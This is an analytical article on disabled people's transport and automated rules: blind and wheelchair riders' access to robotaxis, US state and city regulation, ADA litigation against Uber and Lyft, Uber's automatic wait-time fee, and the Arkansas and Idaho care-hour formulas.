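Driverless cars spare blind riders from being refused by drivers, but only if they can afford the fare. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Waymo rides cost about 30 percent more on average than other ride-hailing trips. Sarah Funes, a partially blind rider in South San Francisco, has had drivers refuse her service dog. She said she would use only Waymo if it did not cost her almost three times as much.

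Suppose a trip costs $15 with a human driver and $19.50 in a robotaxi. If one driver in four refuses a rider's guide dog, the rider meets one refusal for every three completed trips, so the robotaxi costs an extra $13.50 for each refusal avoided. If half of drivers refuse, that falls to $4.50. Many people would pay that to avoid being left at the kerb, but over 500 rides a year the higher fare adds up to $2,250. As with Uber Pet, the rider would pay extra for treatment the law already requires.

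In the foundation's survey, 22 percent of disabled riders said they could not afford another trip in a self-driving car, compared with 14 percent of non-disabled riders. Trips are probably even harder to afford for disabled Americans in general, because the people surveyed were better educated and more likely to have jobs. Subsidies also matter. One Australian participant said he would use a driverless taxi if it cost about the same as the half fare he pays now.

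Wait times are harder to compare. Waymo had about 1,000 cars across the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026, while Uber and Lyft had tens of thousands of drivers. Many of those drivers work only part of the day, so the gap in cars on the road is smaller than these figures suggest, and we can't determine wait times from fleet sizes alone.

If one Uber driver in four refuses a rider with a guide dog at the kerb, a robotaxi could take nearly two minutes longer to arrive than a single Uber and still be as quick on average, because each refusal means waiting for another car. The rider would also avoid the worst days, when several drivers refuse in a row. Blind riders whom drivers accept would wait longer for a robotaxi that slow than for an Uber.

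Riders can also pay for a shorter wait. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced Waymo Premier, a membership that includes priority in matching with cars. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that it costs $29.99 a month and was at first open only to invited riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. When cars are scarce, giving members priority presumably makes others wait longer.

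Most of the country still has no robotaxis. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In Washington, where Stanley and Norman testified, the city council considered allowing robotaxis from 2028 but put off the decision until the new year. Stanley can use them only when she travels. Brunt sometimes travels an hour across the bay from his home just to ride in one.

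### How to audit robotaxis against human drivers

The evidence on blind people's experience of robotaxis consists of testimony, small user studies and one survey. None of it is an audit comparing robotaxis with human drivers by riders' race or disability. Such an audit may not exist yet, though it would be fairly easy to run.

Blind testers would travel fixed routes in a city that has Waymo, Uber and Lyft, and a computer would randomly choose the service for each trip. Guide-dog users who can also travel with a cane would make some trips with the dog and others with the cane, to isolate the effect of the dog. Sighted testers would make the same trips to show how much of any difficulty comes from being blind. The testers should not be well-known advocates or work for Waymo's partners, since the company might treat them unusually well.

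If the true refusal rate is *p* and rides are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* rides is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 rides produced no refusals, we could be 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate is below about 1 percent. At $20 a ride, the fares would come to $6,000. Even 30 rides without a refusal would put the rate below about 10 percent, well under the one in four estimated for human drivers.

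The rides must involve many different riders, dogs and places. If a company excluded large dogs, 300 rides with the same small dog would not reveal it. The result would apply only to the company tested and its rules at the time.

Anyone would expect a low refusal rate from a car with no driver, so the audit would be most useful for what else it recorded.

| Stage | What testers should record |
|---|---|
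| Booking | Fare, predicted wait, and whether a screen reader was enough |
| Pickup | Actual wait, walking distance, roads crossed, time taken to find the car, and whether it left without the rider |
| Ride | Questions about the dog or the rider's age, and how quickly support staff answered |
| Set-down | Distance to the correct door, roads crossed, hazards, and whether the rider needed help from a passer-by |
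| Afterwards | Cleaning fees, account warnings, and missed pickups that the company blamed on the rider |

The most important outcome is whether the first car gets the rider to the right door without help from a stranger. If human-driven cars did this on 95 percent of trips and robotaxis on 85 percent, a study would need about 140 rides in each type of car to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

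An audit by race would need Black and white testers and a wider spread of starting points, since any gap would more likely come from where the company operates and where its cars wait. It would also need more trips, because small differences in wait times are hard to detect.

Robotaxis could serve some disabled riders better, and human drivers others. Suppose one in four human drivers refuses a blind passenger's guide dog, and those who accept her get her to the right door 95 percent of the time. The first car she books would then succeed on about 71 percent of her trips with the dog. A robotaxi that succeeds on 85 percent of trips would be better for her when she travels with the dog, but worse when she travels with a cane and drivers accept her.

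## Wheelchair users and driverless fleets

A rider with a guide dog can compare a robotaxi with a human driver by how often each gets her to the right door. Kelsey Brickl, the advocate who petitioned Nevada's authorities over Waymo, would be unable to take any of her trips in a standard robotaxi because she cannot enter the vehicle. The barrier for her is the choice of vehicle, which was made long before she asked for a ride. She cannot walk, and her power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds (Girnus, 2026, *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*).

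### Why a power wheelchair does not fit

Brickl's chair is in Group 3, a class of powered chairs for people with complex medical needs. It does not fold or fit in a boot, and people who need such chairs generally cannot slide onto a car seat. They have to roll into the vehicle and travel in the chair, so they need a ramp or lift.

The height of a vehicle's floor largely determines how long its ramp must be. If the floor is 16 inches above the road and the ramp rises one inch for every six inches of length, the ramp must be about eight feet long. Lowering the floor to 10 inches shortens the ramp to five feet. But electric cars usually carry their batteries under the floor, and Streetsblog USA reports that these bulky batteries get in the way of ramps.

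Once inside, the chair needs fastening to the floor, because a loose 388-pound object is dangerous to everyone when the car brakes hard. In an ordinary accessible taxi, the driver does this with straps. A robotaxi has nobody on board to fasten them, and remote staff cannot do it. An automatic floor lock might secure the chair instead, but it would have to fit many different chairs.

Wheelchair users who can move to a car seat and stow a folding chair themselves benefit from driverless cars because there is no driver to refuse the chair, as Lyft drivers allegedly did before the company's 2020 settlement. But those who need someone to lift the chair into the boot lose the driver's help.

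### Who chooses the vehicle

Waymo says it cannot buy what nobody makes. In July 2026 its spokesman Matthew Walsh told a District of Columbia Council hearing that Waymo does not manufacture vehicles. It had "not been able to identify an electric vehicle platform" that was both fully wheelchair-accessible and suitable for its equipment, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*

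This is accurate but incomplete. Kagan-Kans also reports that no self-driving car on the market is built to take wheelchairs, and that designing an accessible robotaxi would take a few years. But Waymo has had a few years since 2022, when one of its representatives told the magazine New Mobility that the company was building "a driver, not a vehicle". It has since added a new vehicle, the Ojai van, which it opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). A company that orders vehicles in large numbers can ask a manufacturer for a ramp, though it may be expensive.

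Zoox's robotaxi is harder to excuse because Amazon designed it from scratch, without a steering wheel, and it still cannot take a wheelchair user who stays in the chair. The lack of a suitable car to buy therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years, according to The Nevada Independent.

Tesla also builds its own cars. Its spokesperson told the July hearing that the company was trying to develop a "purpose-built wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicle". Tesla has given no date, and Brickl says the company did not reply when she asked for one.

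Jonathan Rogers, who runs Washington's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, finds Waymo's argument "a little ironic". The city's taxi companies do not own most of their cars or employ their drivers directly, yet they must make 20 percent of their fleets accessible. The comparison is not quite fair, because a taxi company can use a converted minivan with a human driver, while Waymo needs an accessible vehicle that also works with its sensors and computers. But Waymo could run converted minivans with human drivers alongside its robotaxis.

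It already offers something like this in some cities through local partners. The human driver can handle the ramp and the straps, but can also cancel. Kelly Mack, a wheelchair user in Washington, expects most drivers to cancel when she orders an accessible Uber or Lyft. Under this arrangement, people like Mack are still subject to a driver's discretion, while other passengers no longer are.

### Nevada and the duty to refer

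The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) unanimously approved three robotaxi companies for the Las Vegas area on 20 August 2026. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first year, and Waymo and Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber, may run 1,000 each. All three must meet the state's accessibility requirements before carrying passengers.

Those requirements are modest. Nevada's *NRS 706B.180* requires a company to let passengers say whether they need a wheelchair-accessible driverless car. If the company has none, it must direct them to an accessible alternative, but only "if available". Streetsblog USA overstates this as a duty to provide accessible vehicles on request.

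Brickl filed her petition on 26 August. She asked the Authority to reconsider Waymo's approval and to pause the rollout until the company showed how it would serve people like her. The Authority replied that people who were not parties to the case could challenge the decision only in court. Streetsblog USA says that state law allows petitions to the agency within 15 days, a deadline Brickl easily met, and that the Authority did not explain why that rule did not apply. Brickl, who lives in New York, says that her disabilities make emergency litigation in Nevada unrealistic.

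At the time, Waymo said only that it would comply with Nevada's rules and was considering doing more. It now offers the phone number of a local cab company, which probably satisfies the statute but may not get Brickl a ride. When her hotel tried to book her a trip from the airport, one private company quoted $373 each way. Another quoted $254 but could take only chairs of up to 300 pounds. She and her husband eventually changed hotels and paid $1,000 for a "VIP arrival experience" that included transport.

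The same chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes also bans robotaxi companies from charging disabled passengers extra. The ban appears to cover only the company's own fares, not those of a business it refers passengers to. A wheelchair user referred elsewhere could therefore pay many times the robotaxi fare without Waymo breaking the rule.

Brickl aimed her petition at Waymo because Tesla had at least announced an accessible vehicle and Uber had a smaller share of the driverless market. She also thinks Aviari deserves scrutiny, although Uber can draw on experience from the accessible services it already runs with human drivers in several large cities.

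### The failed bill in Washington

Taxis provide about 96 percent of Washington's wheelchair-accessible rides, according to Jonathan Rogers. They provided more than 166,000 of these rides in 2025. The city's paratransit, a shared door-to-door service for disabled people, requires booking at least a day ahead. Mack and her husband once had to go to the airport a day before an early flight because paratransit could not guarantee them an accessible vehicle in time.

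When Uber and Lyft arrived more than a decade ago, the city did not make them provide accessible rides. Rogers calls this a "big flaw" that the council should not repeat with robotaxis. Yet the robotaxi bill introduced in 2026 did not contain the word "wheelchair" and required only that disabled people be able to use the booking app. At the July hearing, blind people were among the bill's most enthusiastic supporters, while some wheelchair users wanted to keep the companies out until they had accessible cars. But the American Foundation for the Blind's *Public Hearing, B26-0684, Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) also urged the council to add accessibility requirements.

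Councilmember Charles Allen then revised the bill substantially. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Greg Rogers, 2026) describes the version dated 9 November. It would have required companies to start adding accessible robotaxis by 1 January 2032, or 18 months after the city certified that one was in commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. If Tesla's plan succeeded, for example, Waymo would have had 18 months to start adding its own. Accessible cars would have had to make up 20 percent of each fleet by 2034.

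With a citywide limit of 800 robotaxis, the requirement would have meant up to 160 accessible ones. That was enough to matter, because each would need to carry about three wheelchair users a day for the fleet to carry as many as taxis do now.

Until then, the bill would have funded transport for disabled people partly by charging companies 7.5 cents a mile. After the city's costs, a quarter of the revenue from this and other fees would have gone to that transport for three years, and half after that. If 800 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the mileage fee would raise about $2.2 million a year. A quarter of that is $550,000, or roughly $3.30 for each accessible taxi ride in 2025, which would help but would not pay for many new vans.

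The council's transportation committee killed the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Robotaxis will stay out for now, as some wheelchair users wanted, but those users also lost the bill's deadline and funding. Blind residents still have to rely on drivers who may refuse their guide dogs.

### San Diego's requests and California's approval

In March 2026, before Waymo arrived, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board asked the city to require that at least 10 percent of the fleet be wheelchair-accessible at all hours, with waits no longer than for other cars. In its letter, *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego*, the board also asked for help for passengers who cannot secure their own chairs, a disability hotline and annual reports of complaints.

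The first two requests would be hard to satisfy together. If free cars are scattered randomly and a share *s* of them are accessible, then

$$\frac{\text{distance to the nearest free accessible car}}{\text{distance to the nearest free car}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Wheelchair users wait longer when fewer cars are accessible because the company must search a larger area to find one, and distance grows with the square root of area. If 10 percent of the fleet is accessible, the nearest accessible car is about 3.2 times as far away as the nearest car of any kind. If an ordinary car takes five minutes to arrive, an accessible one takes about 16. At 20 percent, the share in the Washington bill, it takes about 11. To equalise waits, the company would have to keep many accessible cars free for wheelchair users, and those cars would earn less. A rule about waits would therefore protect riders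 better than a rule about the size of the accessible fleet, though it would cost the company more.

The city probably could not have imposed either rule, because the state regulates robotaxis in California and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had earlier declined to give cities a veto. On 14 August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion and its use of the Ojai van. The approval covers 18 counties, including San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*.

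The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives little scope for the board's concerns, because staff could consider only whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the existing rules. Those rules require safety measures to be accessible to disabled passengers, which is not the same as requiring a vehicle they can enter. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee protested that Waymo would harm the taxi trade. Staff replied that this was a policy question for the commission's open rulemaking. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support, including the National Federation of the Blind of California and the LightHouse in San Francisco.

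The rulemaking has so far concentrated on other matters. The CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, which opened the proceeding in August 2025, has headings for unaccompanied minors, shared rides, customer support and airports, but none for wheelchair access. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision issued in September 2026, deals mainly with administrative matters. It would confirm, for instance, that purpose-built robotaxis do not need equipment meant for human drivers, such as windscreen wipers. The next topic in the proceeding is unaccompanied minors.

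That order of business suits Waymo. In its January 2026 response to questions from the commission, Waymo asked it to address riders aged 14 to 17 first. When asked what accessibility requirements should apply to customer support, the company favoured "further study".

### What the law requires of a company that owns its cars

Federal law has done little so far for people who cannot leave their wheelchairs. Wheelchair users have sued Uber and Lyft for failing to offer enough accessible vehicles. Judges have let such claims proceed, and some cases have settled. In one continuing case, a 2024 settlement required Uber to give drivers incentives to provide accessible rides. But the Congressional Research Service found three cases that went to trial, and the companies won all three.

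The courts thought the plaintiffs had not identified any reasonable change to the companies' policies, because none of their proposals seemed likely to produce a meaningful accessible service and the likely improvements did not justify the cost. One group of plaintiffs suggested that Lyft try different measures and see what worked. The court replied that the law requires "concrete" proposals, not an "iterative process". This standard is hard for plaintiffs to meet, since Lyft knows far more than they do about how to attract drivers. One court also held that wheelchair users were excluded by a shortage of willing drivers with accessible vehicles, not by the companies' policies.

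Much of this reasoning would not apply to a company that owns its fleet. When the CPUC opened its rulemaking, it noted that all the robotaxi companies it had licensed owned and operated their vehicles. Such a company cannot blame a shortage of drivers who own vans with ramps, and it could not easily argue, as Uber did, that it only runs an app.

Plaintiffs could also propose, more concretely, that Waymo buy 50 converted minivans, hire drivers and offer the rides in its own app at its usual fares. Waymo would find it harder to call this unworkable because it already arranges human-driven accessible rides in some cities. It could still object to the cost, or argue that adding human drivers would fundamentally alter a driverless service.

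The ADA does not require companies to buy accessible automobiles, which is a bigger obstacle because it applies to fleets of any size. Under the Transportation Department's ADA rules, however, a taxi company that buys a new van must make it accessible unless its service as a whole is equivalent for wheelchair users, judged by factors such as response times, fares and hours. Journalists call the Ojai a van, but whether it is legally a van or an automobile could be disputed. If it is a van, giving riders a cab company's phone number would probably not count as equivalent service.

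Partnerships make responsibility even less clear. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber. If a wheelchair user sued there, Uber might argue that it does not own the cars, and Waymo might argue that it does not take the bookings.

Local rules and funding seem to have done more than the ADA to get wheelchair-accessible vehicles onto Uber and Lyft. According to records from the lawsuits, the companies have mostly offered them where local governments required or rewarded it, or where partnerships subsidised the service.

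### Whether robotaxis leave wheelchair users worse off

Brickl thinks robotaxis not only fail to help her but also threaten accessible transport that is already "very fragile". Her own trip to Las Vegas is not evidence of this threat, because the service was already failing her when she got those quotes, and Waymo was then still waiting for its final permit.

Her fear has a plausible mechanism. Accessible taxis depend on a taxi trade that mostly carries passengers who don't use wheelchairs. Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis and requires 20 percent of them, or 200, to be accessible. If robotaxis take enough passengers to shrink the fleet to 700, the same requirement would yield only 140. By the square-root rule, the nearest accessible taxi would then be about 20 percent farther away, even though wheelchair users would need as many rides as before. To keep 200 accessible taxis, the city would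 have to raise the requirement to about 29 percent.

Washington is a possible precedent. Kagan-Kans writes that accessible taxi service there has eroded since Uber and Lyft entered the market without the taxis' obligations. Mack and another wheelchair user, Heidi Case, say that transport was improving for them until about ten years ago and has since worsened. They are only two people, however, and the pandemic and a shortage of taxi drivers may also have contributed. The service still provided 166,000 rides in 2025, but measuring how much it declined would require comparable counts from before Uber.

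The argument about public transport is weaker. Streetsblog USA says that about half of ride-hailing and robotaxi trips replace greener travel, much of it on accessible buses and trains, and that transit agencies lose fares as a result. But if the underlying studies mostly concern human-driven cars, they may not apply to robotaxis, which often cost more. Lost fares also wouldn't harm wheelchair users unless agencies then cut services they use.

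California has a more direct funding problem. Its Access for All programme pays for wheelchair-accessible rides with a 10-cent fee on each trip with companies such as Uber and Lyft, which the state classes as transportation network companies. The California Public Utilities Commission has announced more than $15.4 million in spending from the programme. It does not class robotaxi services as transportation network companies, so their trips presumably escape the fee. Waymo provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in the state. If 30,000 of those replaced Uber or Lyft trips, the programme would lose $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. Extending the fee to robotaxis would fix this cheaply.

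Robotaxis might also help wheelchair users indirectly. Accessible taxis carry other passengers too, so if some of those passengers switch to robotaxis, more accessible taxis will be free. Contracts with Waymo could also bring accessible van operators extra work. These benefits might not last if drivers earned less and left the trade. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta already says Waymo is pushing down pay, though the union has an interest in saying so.

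On this evidence, robotaxis clearly do not help people who must travel in their wheelchairs. They could plausibly make things worse, though this is unproven. The risk is probably greatest in cities like Washington, where taxis provide nearly all the accessible rides. The harm could come well before any benefit, because a taxi fleet can shrink within a few years and no accessible robotaxi has a launch date.

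A city could test this by recording accessible rides, unmet requests and waits before and after robotaxis arrive, then comparing the changes with those in similar cities without robotaxis. It would need figures for taxis and human-driven apps as well as robotaxis, because the predicted harm is to the older services. California has collected some of these figures. It requires robotaxi companies to file quarterly reports that include the availability and volume of wheelchair-accessible rides, according to CleanTechnica's *Robotaxis Can Now Collect Cash Money From Passengers In California* (2020). Waymo has asked the commission to let companies with at least three years of driverless service report once a year instead, so a decline would take longer to show up.

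## Fixed rules that penalise people who need more time or care

For years, Uber's app automatically charged many wheelchair users extra for taking more than two minutes to board, without any driver choosing to do so. Even those who could ride in an ordinary car needed time to stow a folding chair. State governments have similarly used formulas to set how many hours of help disabled people get at home. These systems are far simpler than the AI in a robotaxi, but they also take decisions away from people who could have made an exception.

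### Uber's two-minute clock

Uber introduced the wait-time fee in April 2016 in New York, New Jersey, Dallas and Phoenix, and later extended it to every US city it served. Kokalitcheva's *Uber Wants to Charge You For Jerking Around Your Driver* (2016) quotes Uber as saying that when a driver arrives promptly, it is "only fair that they're compensated for their time". This was a reasonable aim. A former Uber driver recalls in The Points Guy's *Uber Cracking Down on Late Riders* that a 15-minute drive to a pickup followed by a ten-minute wait meant nearly half an hour without pay.

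The Justice Department's 2021 complaint describes how the rule worked. The clock started when GPS showed that the car had reached the pickup point. After two minutes, the app charged the passenger by the minute until the trip began. Drivers could not tell the app when they had arrived, and they could not waive the fee.

The app timed boarding as well as lateness, so it treated a passenger who was still upstairs the same as one who was at the kerb folding a wheelchair. The timer could also start with the car in the wrong place, since Uber warns drivers that GPS coordinates "don't always match exactly with the real coordinates". If the car stops round the corner, a blind passenger may use up the two minutes just finding it.

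For a passenger who takes *t* minutes, the charge is

$$\text{fee} = \text{rate per minute} \times (t-2) \quad \text{if } t>2$$

In 2016 UberX charged $0.35 a minute for waiting in New York and $0.10 in Dallas. Someone who needed six minutes to get into the car would have been charged for four of them, which is $1.40 a ride in New York and $0.40 in Dallas. Over 500 rides a year, that comes to $700 in New York and $200 in Dallas. A passenger who could get in straight away would have paid no waiting charge.

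According to the complaint, a woman with quadriplegia, "Passenger A", moved to Louisville in May 2020 for a year of rehabilitation. She took about ten Uber rides a week to a centre five blocks from her flat, and was ready when each car came. Her nursing assistant slid her onto the back seat using a board, fastened her seat belt and stowed her wheelchair, all of which took at least five minutes on average. In August she noticed that Uber had charged her the fee on every ride since May. An employee allegedly told her that the fees were automatic and that Uber could do nothing about them.

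"Passenger B", who has cerebral palsy, did get refunds at first. Then a customer service worker allegedly told him he had reached the maximum.

### Uber's defence and the judge's questions

The Justice Department sued in November 2021, days after Uber began waiving the fee for riders who certified that they had a disability. NPR's *The Justice Department sues Uber over wait time fees* (2021) reports that Uber said the average fee was less than 60 cents and that it had never intended the fee for riders who simply needed longer to get in. Uber also said its policy was to refund such riders when they complained, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Passengers A and B.

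In court, Uber argued that it could charge everyone who kept a driver waiting, whatever the reason. It compared the fee to a luggage charge. Under Transportation Department guidance, a taxi company may charge $1 to put a wheelchair in the boot if it charges $1 for a suitcase. The department's rules also require companies to give disabled passengers adequate time to board, but Uber took this to mean only that a driver must not leave while a passenger is getting in.

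The Justice Department's *United States of America's Opposition to Uber Technologies, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* answered that the luggage fee pays for the same boot space in both cases. The waiting fee charged disabled passengers for boarding time that the law already guaranteed them. The government accepted that Uber could charge a disabled passenger who was late for some other reason. The distinction is convincing, but the app could not make it because it detected only that the car was standing still.

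Judge William Alsup heard the arguments on 13 April 2022. According to Courthouse News Service, he asked about a wheelchair user waiting on the right corner when the driver parks across the street. Charging that passenger did not seem fair to him. He said everybody could board within ten minutes, but that two minutes made it "a closer call".

Alsup refused to dismiss the case but did not find that Uber had broken the law. He thought Uber had a good point that the fee was not a special charge on disabled people, and he wanted to know how often drivers stopped on the wrong side of the street and how much more often disabled riders paid. The two sides settled before the trial, so no court answered those questions.

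### Who gets the waiver

Under the July 2022 settlement, Uber agreed to pay $1,738,500 to 1,159 people who had complained to the company, an average of $1,500 each. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to people who had contacted the government and a $50,000 civil penalty. Another 65,000 or so riders who had signed up for the waiver were to receive credits worth double all the waiting fees they had paid, according to the Justice Department's *Uber Commits to Changes and Pays Millions to Resolve Justice Department Lawsuit*.

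The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement Between the United States and Uber Technologies, Inc* records Uber's denial of any wrongdoing and sets the terms of the waiver. Riders qualify if a disability keeps them, or someone who often travels with them, from boarding before the fee starts. They certify this themselves. Uber may ask how the disability affects boarding, but it may not demand a diagnosis or medical documents. It must offer the waiver for as long as it charges the fee, and it must have a policy of refunding disabled riders who don't have a waiver if they ask within 30 days.

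Uber is also not allowed to tell drivers which riders have the waiver. This is sensible, because drivers might cancel if they knew that a passenger would board slowly and pay nothing for the extra time. But if Uber doesn't pay drivers for the waived minutes, some may still learn to avoid passengers with wheelchairs.

The waiver helps only people who know about it and apply. United Spinal, a disability organisation, quotes Uber as saying it takes at least seven days to start. An older passenger who moves slowly but doesn't think of herself as disabled will probably keep paying. Uber could have helped her by giving everyone six free minutes, but then a passenger who was simply four minutes late would also pay nothing, and the driver would lose money. The waiver protects drivers' pay better, but it requires disabled people to do some paperwork.

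Uber's *Fees and surcharges explained* still lists a waiting fee that begins "a few minutes" after the driver arrives and is waived for certain riders. In its 2025 suit over refused rides, the Justice Department also accuses Uber of imposing illegal charges on disabled passengers.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for help at home with tasks such as getting out of bed, dressing and bathing for people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify them for a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed.

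The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool". From January 2016, an assessor's answers went into a formula that sorted people into "resource utilization groups". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the formula used a person's diagnosis and answers to questions about their needs, and that most people could get fewer than 40 hours of home-based care a week.

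Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, both had their care reduced that year, according to a federal court order published by Leagle. In a later state case, seven people alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. A cut of that size would reduce 30 hours of care a week to about 17, or less than two and a half hours a day.

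*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer, says about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. Some lay in their own waste or developed bed sores because nobody turned them. The lawyer has an interest in the case, and state officials replied that a substantial share of people had gained hours. But the claimants said the state could not produce figures on how many had gained or lost, so the formula's overall effect is hard to know.

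It was hard to correct in individual cases. One advocate told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that patients did not get their hours back even when doctors and nurses testified that they would probably die without more.

The courts intervened, but mainly over how the state had introduced the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the state from cutting the seven claimants' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. It agreed that the claimants faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018 Griffen banned the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it.

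The state then passed an emergency rule that let it keep using the same formula. Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but the state Supreme Court overturned his ruling five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The court found that the department had complied with the ban by adopting the emergency rule. The successful challenge over notice therefore had not required the state to make the formula fairer.

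The claimants' lawyers said the state could simply go back to nurses' judgement. An official told the state's Medicaid director that this was not an option, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The programme's federal approval was based on the assumption that the state would use an objective tool, so the old system was hard to restore.

Arkansas replaced the formula in 2019. The new system was simpler, but it classified 30 percent of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to the second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. That would be about 2,400 people if the programme still had 8,000 members. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal.

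Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) says the organisation warned the state at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that it was failing to keep benefits in place during appeals. In December 2022, a federal appeals court allowed three people to seek damages from the responsible officials personally. The state settled for $460,000 in August 2023 and promised changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

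### A secret formula in Idaho

Idaho built its own formula to estimate the cost of caring for each severely disabled person, and gave people that amount to pay for help. Around 2011, a new version cut some people's funds by as much as 42 percent. When they asked how the amounts had been calculated, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012.

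The lawsuit revealed why the state's figures might be wrong. University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports that Idaho started with deeply flawed data, threw most of it away and built the tool from the rest. A court wrote that people received "no explanation for the denial" and had no written standards to consult. They could appeal, but Richard Eppink of the ACLU said the people hearing appeals did not understand the formula either and thought they had no authority to question it. Idaho has since agreed to improve the tool.

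Even a sound policy can go wrong when programmers turn it into code. In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, which wrongly denied health coverage to some pregnant women. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, who describes the case, argues that people need to understand what an automated system is doing and have a meaningful way to challenge it.

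Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs care assessment systems, agrees that most people cannot easily understand such formulas but doesn't see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he says. But anyone can see whether a washing machine has cleaned the clothes. A person with too few hours of care can see that she needs more help, but to appeal effectively she also needs to know whether the cause is a wrong answer on a form, a coding error or a decision to spend less, and she can't tell which it is.

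Fries argues more convincingly that a formula lets officials use evidence to share out limited money. He also thought Arkansas handled the change badly. He recommends letting people keep their existing hours, or at least changing them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results.

### Discretion allows both prejudice and mercy

Fries's last suggestion would bring back some of the discretion that these systems removed. Arkansas had defended its formula partly by arguing that nurses' decisions were open to favouritism. The claimants replied that there was no evidence of such bias in the state. The worry is still reasonable, because a nurse who can add ten hours for a patient who lives alone could also use that discretion to favour a patient she likes.

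The same is true of Uber's fee. Suppose drivers could waive it, and did so for 85 of 100 white wheelchair users and 60 of 100 Black ones. Under a fixed rule, all 200 would pay. The racial gap would disappear, but only because 145 people would lose their waivers. Auditors who checked only for differences between Black and white passengers would count this as a success.

A company or agency can keep some leniency by letting staff depart from a rule only in a person's favour. Drivers could waive a fee but not impose one, and nurses could add hours to the formula's result but not subtract them. Some staff would still be kinder to people of their own race, but they could not leave anyone worse off than the rule does. Software could record each exception, letting the organisation check who received them.

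However, exceptions cost money. A driver who waives a fee loses that pay unless Uber covers it, and if nurses add hours for nearly everyone, the state may have to lower the basic allowance. A budget for exceptions would limit the cost, but someone would then have to choose between deserving cases.

Putting a person in the process isn't enough if that person has little room to show mercy. Passenger B reached a person at Uber, but that person was applying another rule, a cap on refunds. In Idaho, the people hearing appeals felt unable to overrule the formula because they lacked the expertise.

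### How long it took to repair the rules

Defenders of written rules can reply that a bad rule is easier to deal with than many biased people, because anyone can find and challenge the rule, and one change fixes it for everybody. These cases give that argument mixed support.

| Problem | Began | Early challenge | Main remedy | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fee for slow boarding | April 2016 | Rider's complaint, 2018 | Waiver, November 2021 | 5 years 7 months |
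| Arkansas's care formula | January 2016 | Federal lawsuit, 2016 | New system, 2019 | About 3 years |
| Arkansas's cuts during appeals | By 2016 | Legal Aid's warnings, from 2016 | Settlement, August 2023 | About 7 years |

People in Arkansas noticed quickly when they lost hours of care. Small charges on a receipt are easier to miss, and Passenger B paid them for about eight months before he noticed. Uber identified 1,159 people who had complained about the fee and their disability, but about 65,000 others signed up for the waiver in its first six months. Some of them may never have paid a fee, and some may not have been entitled to the waiver, since Uber took their word for it. Even so, most of the people affected probably didn't complain.

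The problems took much longer to fix than to detect. Uber's staff were hearing about the problem by 2018, and Legal Aid kept writing to Arkansas for years. The organisations had limited reason to hurry while the harm fell on other people. In Arkansas, the early court victory protected only the seven people who had sued, so the formula still applied to everyone else while the case continued.

The argument looks stronger once an organisation decides to act. Uber could stop the charges for tens of thousands of riders by changing a setting on their accounts, but its 2016 settlement over service animals had to change how a huge number of drivers behaved, and complaints did not materially fall. A single change can also harm many people, as when Arkansas's replacement system found nearly a third of people ineligible.

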